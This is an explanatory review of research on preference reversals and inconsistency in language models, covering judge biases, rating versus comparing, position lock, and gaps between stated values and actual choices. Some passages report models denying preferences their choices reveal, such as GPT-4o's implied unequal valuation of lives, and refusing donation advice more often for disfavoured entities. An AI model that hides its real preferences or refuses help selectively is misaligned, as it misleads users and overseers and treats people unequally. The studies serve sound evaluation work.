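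Wording could strengthen, weaken or reverse a leaning. When one prompt asked which item the model "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly chose whatever came first in the alphabet or on the number line. This is a reasonable reading of the question, so it is not a true reversal. It is harder to explain why "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" sometimes gave unusual results, since it seems to ask the same thing as the other prompts. Differences between wordings accounted for 1% to 20% of the variation in results, depending on the model and the kind of item. For Gemini 3 Flash, the effect on numbers and names was indistinguishable from noise.

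Blumer and colleagues also tested whether the choices fit any single ranking from best to worst. For every possible pair in earlier sets of items, they took the majority verdict across the 50 wordings, then looked for the ranking that contradicted the fewest verdicts. That ranking conflicted with about 7% of verdicts on names, 9% on cities and 17% on numbers. The conflict rate varied far more between individual wordings. When the question was which number to "put first", only 0.2% of verdicts conflicted with the best ranking, but when it was which number the model would "personally fancy", a third did. This fits the idea of constructed preferences, because "put first" supplies a rule for choosing, while "personally fancy" leaves the model to find one.

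Only the cities test making a list and then choosing from it, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them. The first names came from the US census and the numbers from random sampling, so Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only model that judged its own output. Its list of cities goes through one theme at a time. The seasonal names Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell appear together, and a later group covers medieval trades, with names like Wainwright's Wheel.

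When it later chose between names, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured ancient cities, places from mythology and locations from the video game *The Sims 4* under nearly every wording, and disfavoured names based on medieval trades and chess. It had written 18 names on a theme it then tended to reject. Length may explain part of this, since all four models tended to choose the shorter name, and Rome and Troy are much shorter than Wainwright's Wheel. Asking for 200 names also forces a model to go beyond its favourites.

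A name's position in the list seems to matter less. In Blumer and colleagues' results, cities generated earlier won only 42% to 49% of comparisons, and none of these figures differs significantly from 50%, although the paper says that models favour earlier cities. Position is also a poor measure of what a model prefers to write, because names come in groups that share a theme. A better test would be to request many short lists, count how often each name appears, and compare those counts with the model's choices.

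### Better writers are usually better judges

Models that rank higher as writers also tend to rank higher as judges, which seems at first to contradict the evidence above. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models twice, using GPT-4o as the standard both times. It ranked them as writers by how often GPT-4o preferred their responses to those of an older GPT-4 model, and as judges by how often they agreed with GPT-4o's choices. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.971 on a set of mostly technical requests (Arena-Hard) and 0.839 on more open-ended ones (AlpacaEval).

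These figures exclude comparisons in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the two responses swapped places, which made up 51% of the comparisons on Arena-Hard and 58% on AlpacaEval. With all comparisons included, the correlations were 0.793 and 0.743. Using GPT-4o as the only standard could also inflate the correlations, since a model whose preferences match GPT-4o's will do well at both writing and judging. To check against human opinion, Liu and colleagues ranked 23 models only as judges and compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes for responses. The correlation was 0.856 with GPT-4o as the standard and 0.885 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so GPT-4o's preferences alone don't explain the link between writing and judging.

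A similar pattern appears on tasks with right answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models that answered more accurately also tended to judge more accurately, with correlations across models of 0.795 for mathematics, 0.708 for general knowledge and 0.899 for programming.

Such correlations are compatible with frequent reversals inside each model, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Take three invented models and many pairs of responses, where people prefer one response in each pair. We can record how often each model favours that response when writing (by giving it a higher probability) and when judging (by picking it). If these rates are *w* and *j*, and the model's departures from people's choices are independent in the two modes, its writing and judging will disagree on this share of pairs:

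w(1 − j) + (1 − w)j

| Model | Matches people when writing | Matches people when judging | Least possible disagreement | Disagreement if independent | Greatest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 65% | 5% | 47% | 75% |
| B | 70% | 75% | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| C | 80% | 85% | 5% | 29% | 35% |

The better writer is always the better judge, so the correlation across models is exactly 1. Yet model A's writing and judging might disagree on 5% of pairs or on 75%, because the correlation depends only on each model's overall rates for writing and judging. How often a model reverses itself depends on whether it departs from people's choices on the same pairs in both tasks.

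A comparison between models can also miss a reversal that they all share, because a shared bias can leave their ranking unchanged. In all eight models tested in PROFILE, length influenced writing summaries more than judging them.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models answer questions and judge whether answers by three other models were correct. The tasks included creative writing, with human preferences as the standard. Models that answered better usually judged better too. The researchers also tested whether each model judged more accurately on the questions it had answered correctly itself.

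A simple correlation would be misleading here, because the judges approved answers too readily. On the writing task, the share of answers they approved exceeded the share that were correct by 23 to 36 percentage points. A judge like this does well on questions that most models get right, whether or not it draws on its own ability to answer them. Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the influence of whether the judged answer was correct:

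r(G,J given A) = (r_GJ − r_GA r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

G records whether the model answered the question correctly itself, J whether its judgment was correct, and A whether the answer it judged was correct. Of the 33 partial correlations that Lin and colleagues report in detail, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. On creative writing they ranged from 0.12 to 0.46. These correlations compare success at generating and judging, so they don't directly count reversals, but they show that how well a model writes a particular answer only weakly predicts how well it will judge someone else's.

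The link became much stronger when Lin and colleagues showed each judge its own answer as a reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and several exceeded 0.9 on creative writing. On a general knowledge test, however, the reference improved judging only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly, since a judge with a wrong reference may reject a right answer that doesn't match it. In creative writing, the same method could lead a judge to mark down a good story because it differs from the judge's own.

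## Rating compared with ranking by language model judges

When a model writes one set of summaries and judges another, both the task and the texts differ. A cleaner test keeps the options fixed and changes only the form of the judgment, for example from scoring each option separately to choosing between them. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with bets, and the closest test on models repeats their experiment.

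### The gambling experiment on models

*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. The experiment used 28 pairs of bets, each with one bet that offered a likely, modest win and one that offered an unlikely, larger win. For every pair, each model chose between the two bets ten times and named a selling price for each bet ten times, always in a fresh conversation. Each model did this at both the lowest and highest reasoning settings its provider offered.

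Since every answer comes from a separate conversation, individual choices can't be matched to individual prices, so the post compares rates instead. Let p be the share of choices that go to the safer bet. Let q be the chance that a random price for the safer bet is higher than a random price for the long shot, counting ties as half. Pairing choices and prices at random gives a rate of p(1 − q) for the reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic expected and (1 − p)q for the opposite one. A model that chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher 35% of the time has a total reversal rate of 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59.

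| Who answered | Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, lowest reasoning setting | 38.9% | 9.5% |
| Four models, highest reasoning setting | 25.4% | 5.3% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, selling prices, imaginary money | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Their casino players, good bets | 38.2% | 5.2% |

The models' pattern resembles the human one, although the bets and the way of counting differ. More reasoning reduced the overall reversal rate from 48.4% to 30.7%, with a drop in all four models. The models also wrote about ten times as much on average at the higher reasoning setting, which may have contributed, but Gemini's rate fell even though its answers did not get longer. The models rarely contradicted themselves on eight further pairs in which one bet was plainly better, so their reversals do not come simply from a failure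 to compare bets.

The expected kind of reversal was four to five times as common as the opposite kind. Purely random answers would not produce this imbalance, but unequal error rates could explain some of it, as in the human experiments. A stricter test would count the pairs in which a model chooses the safer bet more than half the time and also prices it lower more than half the time. The averages in the table do not show how many pairs meet both conditions.

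### Near-ties and forced choices

A judge that scores two responses almost equally may still pick one when comparing them, and this mismatch is not a reversal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged a pair of responses to each of 29 questions. Each judge scored each response out of 10 fifty times and compared the two another fifty times, in random order. The average gap between the two responses' mean scores was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. When comparing, the judges still usually picked a winner, but an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on a question went against the majority, and the share was more than a fifth on 8 of the 29 questions.

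These are mostly near-ties. Yagubyan deliberately used strong responses, which averaged more than 9 out of 10, and repeated scores for the same response typically varied by about 0.6 points. If those errors are independent and normally distributed, a response with a true advantage of 0.19 points would outscore its rival about 59% of the time when each is scored once, and one with an advantage of 0.36 points about 66% of the time. With differences this small, we should expect the winner to change between runs, and the two modes don't contradict each other.

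On about a third of the questions, each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times. This could happen even with a tiny gap in scores, since a comparison may detect a difference too small to change a score reliably. It would be a reversal only if the verdict favoured the response with the lower average score.

One of Yagubyan's results might be such a case. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured "response A" on 21 of the 29 questions, although the B responses had slightly higher scores on average across both judges (9.4 against 9.3). But Yagubyan uses the label A both for the responses GPT-4o-mini wrote and for whichever response came first, so the result could reflect the model's preference for its own writing or for the first position.

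Much of the instability comes from random sampling. When Yagubyan set the models to give their most probable answer each time, the share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A second prompt with the same meaning still changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, so repetition does not remove the effect of wording.

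Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested judges on pairs of responses where a tie was the right answer. Each pair contained a response that followed three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and a model's rewrite that still followed them but was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open models from the Llama and Qwen families judged only how well each response followed the instructions. The models gave both versions the same score on a scale from 1 to 7 in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the two versions directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed ties, and they tended to prefer the rewrite.

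Giving judges the option of a tie is therefore not enough to make them use it. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) found the same with Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, three models built to return a choice or a score instead of a written answer. All three could choose "no preference". On 187 pairs of short humorous texts where most people had found neither funnier, the models chose it 10% to 47% of the time. On 53 pairs of responses that people had on balance found equally good, none of the models ever chose it.

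### When scores and comparisons point in opposite directions

When a judge ties two responses in one mode and picks a winner in the other, the modes differ in sensitivity. Tripathi and colleagues also found something closer to a true reversal. They built pairs in which one response followed all three instructions and the other broke one, two or all three. The larger Llama and Qwen judges generally identified the better response in both modes. After the researchers rewrote only the faulty response in an assertive style, comparisons became much less accurate, especially when that response broke only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of the scores barely changed.

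On some of these pairs, the same judge must have scored the compliant response higher but picked the faulty one in a direct comparison. The texts and the criterion were the same in both modes, and the shift consistently favoured assertive writing. Tripathi and colleagues also read the judges' preferences from their token probabilities, with each pair shown in both orders, so random sampling is an unlikely explanation. This is the best evidence here of a systematic reversal between scoring and comparing texts. A simple program can check whether a response follows the formatting instructions, so we can also tell which mode is wrong.

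Their best-known figures show how easily style can influence each mode of judging. Using answers to open-ended questions from a benchmark called MT-Bench, they changed the style of whichever response a judge had not preferred. The preference flipped in about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of pairs of scores. Part of this difference may come from the coarseness of the scoring scale, since a small effect of style can decide a comparison without changing a score. These flips are not preference reversals in the strict sense, because the text changes between the two judgments.

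Hsee's explanation for the music dictionaries fits this result better. A judge can check a single response for a missing keyword, but may notice an assertive tone only beside a plainer one. The prominence effect, in which people who choose give extra weight to the attribute they consider most important, does not fit. Under the prompt, only the instructions were supposed to matter, yet the judges gave them less weight when comparing responses than when scoring them.

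### When a second response improves judgment

A second response can also supply useful information. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected human grades from 1 to 5 for pairs of responses in 47 language varieties. The grades covered fluency, tone and knowledge of the local culture. Eight models then graded the responses, either one at a time or two together. The researchers inferred preferences from the two grades and allowed ties, so the models never had to pick a winner. As with Hsee's dictionaries, the scale stayed the same and only the presence of an alternative changed.

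When models graded two responses together rather than separately, their agreement with people on which was better, or whether they tied, rose by 10 to 18 percentage points. GPT-4.1's agreement rose from 42% to 59%, so its outcome must have changed on at least 17% of the pairs, although many of these may have been ties that became wins. Showing the models three graded examples instead raised agreement by at most three points.

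Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found no such advantage for comparisons when they used scores more carefully. Their models judged how much fear of immigration survey answers expressed, how negative campaign advertisements were, and how much members of Congress were grandstanding in hearings. For ratings, they averaged the scores from 1 to 9, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. For comparisons, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the verdicts into scores. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 72B when the prompt included five examples.

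| Texts | Agreement with people on pairs, comparing | Agreement with people on pairs, rating | Rank correlation with people, comparing | Rank correlation with people, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 77% | 77% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Negative advertisements | 81% | 81% | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Grandstanding | 67% | 67% | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Ratings ordered the texts at least as well as comparisons did, but comparisons sometimes measured the distances between texts more accurately. On grandstanding, for example, the typical error was 0.19 for comparisons and 0.29 for ratings.

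Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the researchers read the scores. Models often use only a few numbers on a scale (Llama 3.3 70B gave most advertisements either a 1 or an 8), so two texts can tie even when the model slightly favours one. Suppose a model gives each of two texts a 7 with probability 0.6, but with probability 0.4 it gives the first an 8 and the second a 6. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 7.4 and 6.6. When Licht and colleagues used scores without this weighting, comparisons did better, which agrees with the results from MENLO, where models wrote down a grade.

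The human standard in MENLO also favoured joint grading, because the annotators saw both responses when they graded them, and a model that saw only one had less information. This can't be the whole explanation, since Licht and colleagues also took their standard from human comparisons and ratings still did well.

The kind of text being judged probably matters too. MENLO's pairs answered the same request, so a judge could see from one response what the other had left out. Comparing two advertisements about different candidates reveals less about either one. In Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, the judge could check each response against the instructions separately, so it did not need a second response. Seeing both responses seems to help when quality is relative and to hurt when it makes an irrelevant difference more noticeable.

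### Errors that repetition and averaging can hide

Researchers usually present each pair in both orders and average the results, but this can hide position bias without removing it. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 two-option dilemmas. The models answered each dilemma with a single letter, 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so it chose each option half the time and its average matched that of a model with no preference.

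Won and colleagues call this *position lock* and count a dilemma as locked if the most common letter is the same in both orders. Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 of the 18 dilemmas and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 18, while an indifferent model would be locked on about a third by chance. When both models had access to reasoning, the share of locked dilemmas fell to 22%.

These were dilemmas about values, not comparisons of responses, but the same arithmetic applies to judges. Suppose a judge answers by position in a share λ of comparisons and picks response A with probability p in the rest. Averaged over both orders, A wins

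λ/2 + (1 − λ)p

of the time. If λ is 0.6 and p is 0.9, A wins 66% of comparisons. A researcher who saw only this figure would conclude that the judge slightly prefers A, when it strongly prefers A but seldom answers on that basis. If the judge's scores put A far ahead, the two modes would seem to disagree about the strength of the preference. The problem may be common, since Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed more than half of its verdicts when two responses swapped places. Reporting the two orders separately would reveal it.

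A model can also give a stable answer because it misread the question. Agrawal and Mamidi asked their three models which of two responses was more helpful and, separately, which was less helpful. Clef Flash picked the same response both times on 68% of pairs, although it changed its answer only about 3% of the time when an identical question was repeated. This systematically violates procedure invariance, but it is hard to call it a preference, because the model probably gave too little weight to the word "less". When Agrawal and Mamidi asked for the worse of two summaries and took the other one as the model's preference, Clef Flash's agreement with people fell from 74% to 51%, while Perplexity Decider's did not fall.

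Changing the rating scale mostly shifted the scores without changing their order. Jev's scores moved by up to 7.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when the number of rating levels changed, but its rankings under the different scales correlated at 0.96 or higher. A developer who keeps every response above a fixed score could therefore keep different responses after a change of scale, even if the judge's ranking barely changed.

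### Several orderings in one model

Even comparisons alone may not fit a single ranking. Tripathi and colleagues found circular preferences, in which a judge picked A over B and B over C but not A over C, in about 11% of cases with a small Llama 3 model and 8% with a larger one. To test whether such circles could be noise, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare 50 items on each of four topics: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They repeated every comparison in both orders and with four wordings.

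If each item has one hidden score and every choice adds independent random noise, then when A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more than any single noisy ranking could explain, even when the wording and the order stayed the same. In one dilemma about a runaway car, the small OpenAI model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

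Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which a language model switches between up to five orderings, using each for some share of its answers. For most combinations of language model and topic, the statistical model predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering, and the gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. Gemma 4 31B needed one ordering for the moral dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five.

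These orderings may not be separate sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, which is confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues also note that their method can't fully distinguish multiple orderings from correlated errors across comparisons.

They collected only choices, but switching between orderings could also make choices and ratings conflict. For example, a hypothetical judge might judge by accuracy in 60% of its runs and by style in the other 40%.

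| Standard | Share of runs | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 7 | 6 | A |
| Style | 40% | 3 | 8 | B |
| All runs | 100% | 5.4 on average | 6.8 on average | A in 60% of runs |

Under each standard, the judge puts A and B in the same order whether it rates or ranks them, yet overall it chooses A more often and gives B the higher average rating. The reversal remains when we compare individual scores instead of averages. If we draw A's score from one run and B's from another, B's is higher 64% of the time.

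The same thing could have happened in the gambling experiment, because the prices for the two bets came from separate conversations. The LessWrong post mentions this possibility and proposes collecting both answers in one conversation. If the reversals come from switching standards, they should become less common when a model prices both bets together and applies the same standard to each.

### Whether models favour attributes that match the scale

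None of the studies reported here shows scale compatibility, in which models give an attribute more weight because it is on the same scale as the answer. The gambling results fit this explanation, since asking for a price in dollars favoured the bet with the larger dollar prize. But the models saw the bets together when choosing and separately when pricing, as in Lichtenstein and Slovic's original experiment, so the answer scale was not the only difference between the two tasks.

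The models may also have learned the pattern from text about these well-known experiments, or from other examples of human choices. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about economic preferences. This result is compatible with learning from human text, but it does not explain why a model would choose one bet and price the other higher.

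A better test would repeat Shubatt and Yang's experiment by having a model value the bets once in dollars and once in chances of winning a fixed prize. Scale compatibility and noisy valuation both predict that the long shots would lose their advantage in the second task, so the test would also need to measure how much the model's valuations vary between runs. If noise is the cause, the bias should be larger where the model is less certain. Unfamiliar bets with unusual wording would reduce the risk that the model recognises the experiment.

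Scale compatibility is harder to test with ordinary responses, because few features of a text correspond to a score from 1 to 10. Product reviews with star ratings would be one exception. A model judge would show evidence of scale compatibility if it gave the stars the most weight when scoring a review out of five, less when comparing two reviews, and the least when answering in words.

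## What models say and what they choose

The models in the gambling experiment chose between the same bets they priced. A different inconsistency arises when a model's decision in a particular case conflicts with a general principle it has endorsed. For example, a model may rank honesty above kindness and then advise a white lie. Economists call the preference a person declares a *stated preference* and the one their choices imply a *revealed preference*. Beliefs can be inconsistent in a similar way, when a model reports one probability but acts as if it held another.

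### Principles and forced choices

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings. One was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. In separate conversations, the models then made choices in particular cases. In one case, a nurse walks into a room and speaks, and the model must refer to the nurse as "she" or "he". Gu and colleagues measured how much the chance of following a principle changed between the general question and the cases. The average change was about 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

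Not all of these shifts are contradictions. A model whose support for a principle falls from 95% to 60% still favours that principle. The nurse question has no neutral answer, so a single "she" can't show that the model relies on a stereotype. In another example, the model says whether people in general put looks before money when choosing a partner, then picks a partner in the role of a man called Peter. Any pick is compatible with any view about people in general.

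*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) linked stated principles more closely to choices. It covered 56 values, such as equality and social power, in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics. A model stated whether it agreed with a value in a setting, then picked between two actions, one written to express agreement with the value and the other disagreement. For health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini said it disagreed with social power but picked the action that expressed it. A typical action for this value is deciding which health care provider the family visits and making sure everyone complies.

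Shen and colleagues summarise the match with an F1 score, on which 1 means complete agreement. GPT-4o-mini did best of the seven models, with 0.564. This sounds as if it contradicted itself almost half the time, but its statements and actions conflicted in only 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15%. The two figures fit together if the score depends on the values that the model rejected:

F1 = 2 × (rejected both times) / (2 × (rejected both times) + conflicts)

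With 1,144 conflicts, a score of 0.564 implies that the model rejected a value both times in about 740 cases. The formula excludes the other 5,500 or so cases, in which the model accepted the value both times.

Both designs can show whether a model's principles predict its answers about concrete cases. They show less about how the model would behave in deployment, because in these tests it only picks a letter or an action from a list, and its choice has no consequences.

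### Allowing a model not to choose

Part of the measured gap comes from forcing models to choose at all. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Mind the Gap*, a January paper with the same main title as the earlier one by Song and colleagues. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, drawn from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave.

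To measure stated preferences, Mahajan and colleagues asked models which of two values should generally take priority, for every pair in both orders and in five wordings. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which the model plays an AI system. For example, a system monitoring a clinical trial might have to choose between reporting a lie and letting it stand to save a life. Reporting the lie counts as a win for truthfulness, and letting it stand counts as a win for protection and care. They converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and compared the resulting order of the 16 values with the stated one.

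They ran this comparison under three protocols. In a forced choice, the model had to pick a side. In an open choice, it could also answer that the two sides were equal or that the answer depended on the situation. They left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings | Link between that correlation and the model's capability |
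|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 |
| Open | Forced | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| Open | Open | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

The last column covers the 16 models with a capability score, and only the middle figure is statistically significant. A researcher using the first protocol would conclude that Llama's stated values hardly predict its choices and that more capable models are no more consistent. A researcher using the second would conclude the opposite on both points.

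The first change, from 0.2 to 0.7, probably reflects how models break ties. A model that regards two values as equally important must still pick one under the forced protocol, perhaps because it came first or sounds more familiar. If the tie-breaking rule has nothing to do with the dilemmas, it dilutes the correlation:

measured correlation = correlation for real priorities × √(share of variation due to real priorities)

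Suppose a model's real priorities correlate at 0.8 with its choices in the dilemmas. The measured correlation is 0.57 if tie-breaking supplies half of the variance in its stated scores, and 0.25 if it supplies 90%. Letting the model decline removes many of these arbitrary picks.

It also removes the difficult comparisons, so the higher figure covers only cases where a model gave a non-neutral answer. There may be few of these, since 48% to 100% of answers to the abstract comparisons were neutral, depending on the model.

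The drop to near zero under the third protocol has a different cause. Some models gave neutral answers to almost all the dilemmas. If a model is neutral on 95% of them, only 150 remain for ranking 16 values, and those are unlikely to be typical. A near-zero correlation then reflects a lack of usable choices more than a conflict between what the model says and what it chooses. Including the neutral answers would not help, because they would create too many ties for a meaningful ranking. Mahajan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring neutrality separately.

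A neutral answer to an abstract question is often the best one, since whether privacy should outweigh security depends on the case. A model that answers "it depends" and then decides each case on its details has not contradicted itself. In deployment, however, a model may have no neutral option, because if it puts off reporting a lie, it lets the lie stand. The second protocol allows neutral answers to abstract questions but requires a decision in specific cases, so it is the most informative of the three about conduct, although the model still only describes what it would do.

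Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by instructing each model to follow its own stated ranking and always favour the higher value. A few small models became more consistent, but many models, including those in the Claude family, became less so. This may be because a strict ranking is a poor rule for real decisions. If privacy ranks just above protection, for example, a model must avoid a trivial breach of privacy even if that leaves someone in serious danger.

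### Values in longer answers

People usually want a model to write more than a single letter such as A or B. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values behind short and long answers to 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, a woman called Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it reflects values such as honesty and courage, while keeping it to herself reflects privacy and independence.

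Nair and Wang used each model's short decisions to estimate how strongly it favoured each of 301 values. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it preferred most. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument, and Nair and Wang ranked the values by how early they first appeared, on average.

In all five families of small open models, rankings from short answers correlated only weakly with those from long answers. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences strengthened the correlation modestly. Among the long answers, rankings from lists of 5 arguments also correlated only weakly with those from lists of 10 or 20, so just asking for more arguments could change which values a model seemed to hold.

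Some of this disagreement comes from the method. A value's rank in the long answers depends only on the answers that mention it, so a value mentioned first in just one answer outranks a value mentioned second in 500. In the short answers, a value rises in the ranking only when the model picks the side that value supports. The two rankings therefore measure different things and could disagree even if the model were consistent.

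Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, studied advice-giving, which is closer to ordinary use. They collected 4,941 situations in which a person wants advice. For each one, a model first said whether the advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Separately, it wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of written reasoning. Two versions of GPT-4.1 then identified which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

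Reasoning might help, since it gives the model a chance to consider its values before it writes. The table shows how closely the model's advice matched its stated values in 500 of the situations, measured by the average F1 score across the three possible labels.

| Model | Advice written directly | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
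| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning lowered the match in three models and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash. A second measure scores encouraging, neutral and discouraging as 1, 0 and −1, then adds up the differences between a model's advice and its stated values across the ten values. For GPT-4o, this total averaged 3.37 for direct advice and 3.57 with reasoning, so reasoning widened the gap only slightly.

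The gap exists partly because a reply has limited room. Advice that doesn't mention a value is scored as neutral towards it, so if a model's stated answer is to encourage six values and its reply focuses on two, its score drops for the other four. GPT-4o often included achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, which may have been a sensible way to keep the advice focused. Labelling errors also lower the scores, since the automatic labels agreed with human labels less well than two people agreed with each other.

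Rakshit and colleagues got better results by correcting the finished advice than by correcting the reasoning. However, the correction system used the same value detector as the scoring, so some of the gain may come from writing to suit the detector. Their design can show which values reach a user in a single reply, but not how a model behaves over a long conversation or whether its reasoning would help more if it had been trained to reason about values.

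### Coherent choices and what follows from them

A model's choices may also be consistent with one another without predicting what it does. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models make forced choices between outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then estimated a *utility*, a number for how much the model values each outcome, using a formula that resembles Bradley-Terry but assumes normally distributed noise:

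P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 1, the model should pick the better one about 76% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better, so their choices looked more like those of an agent with one set of values. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences, compared with 25% for random choices. The utilities also implied some disturbing exchange rates, such as GPT-4o valuing one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny this preference when asked outright.

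This is strong evidence that the models' forced choices are consistent, but the method may somewhat overstate that consistency. The models had no neutral option, and *Mind the Gap* suggests that many would have used one. Averaging over the two orders of presentation can also hide the position lock that Won and colleagues described. Finally, the 500 outcomes differ so much that many choices are easy, whereas circular preferences are most likely among options of similar value.

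Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. These answers are still only statements, and the experiment did not test whether a model works harder, or gives different help, when an outcome it favours is at stake.

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether preferences predict behavior in five frontier models (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026). They measured each model's preferences among 72 entities to which a user might donate, using all 2,556 possible pairs. They then gave each model other tasks in separate conversations, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. No prompt told the models to act on their preferences.

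| What the model did | Relation to its preferences in pairs |
|---|---|
| Ranked the entities in a single list | Correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advised which of two entities should get a donation | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divided $100,000 among the entities | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refused to give donation advice | More often for less preferred entities (correlation of 0.57 to 0.83) |
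| Answered reading questions to win money for an entity | Slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, less accurate in one, no clear effect in two |
| Carried out complex tasks as an agent | No effect found |

The relation weakens as the task becomes less like the original question. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question, and the donation prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are better evidence because a model that refuses more often for some entities treats users differently without stating a preference.

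This design is more informative about deployment than one that records only choices, because it measures the help a user would receive. The results suggest that a model's preferences can influence its recommendations and refusals, but give little reason to expect those preferences to affect the quality of its work. But Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results may not apply to agents that reason at length.

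### Reported probabilities and decisions

Beliefs allow a sharper test than values because researchers can compare a reported probability with both the model's decision and the actual outcome. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that if a reported probability is the belief behind a decision, anyone who knows the probability should learn nothing more about the outcome from the decision.

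Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have the disease. The model treats the patients differently when asked separately for a diagnosis.

| Model's diagnosis | Patients | Patients who have the disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| No heart disease | 60 | 10 | 17% |

The report of 30% is accurate for the group as a whole. But the diagnoses separate patients at higher risk from those at lower risk, so they carry information that the report leaves out. For the report to pass the test, both rows would need the same share. In symbols:

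P(ill | reported probability, decision) = P(ill | reported probability)

Statisticians call this *sufficiency*, because the reported probability is sufficient to summarise the model's information about the outcome. Sufficiency does not require accuracy. If 60% of the patients in both rows had been ill, the report of 30% would have been badly wrong but would still have passed.

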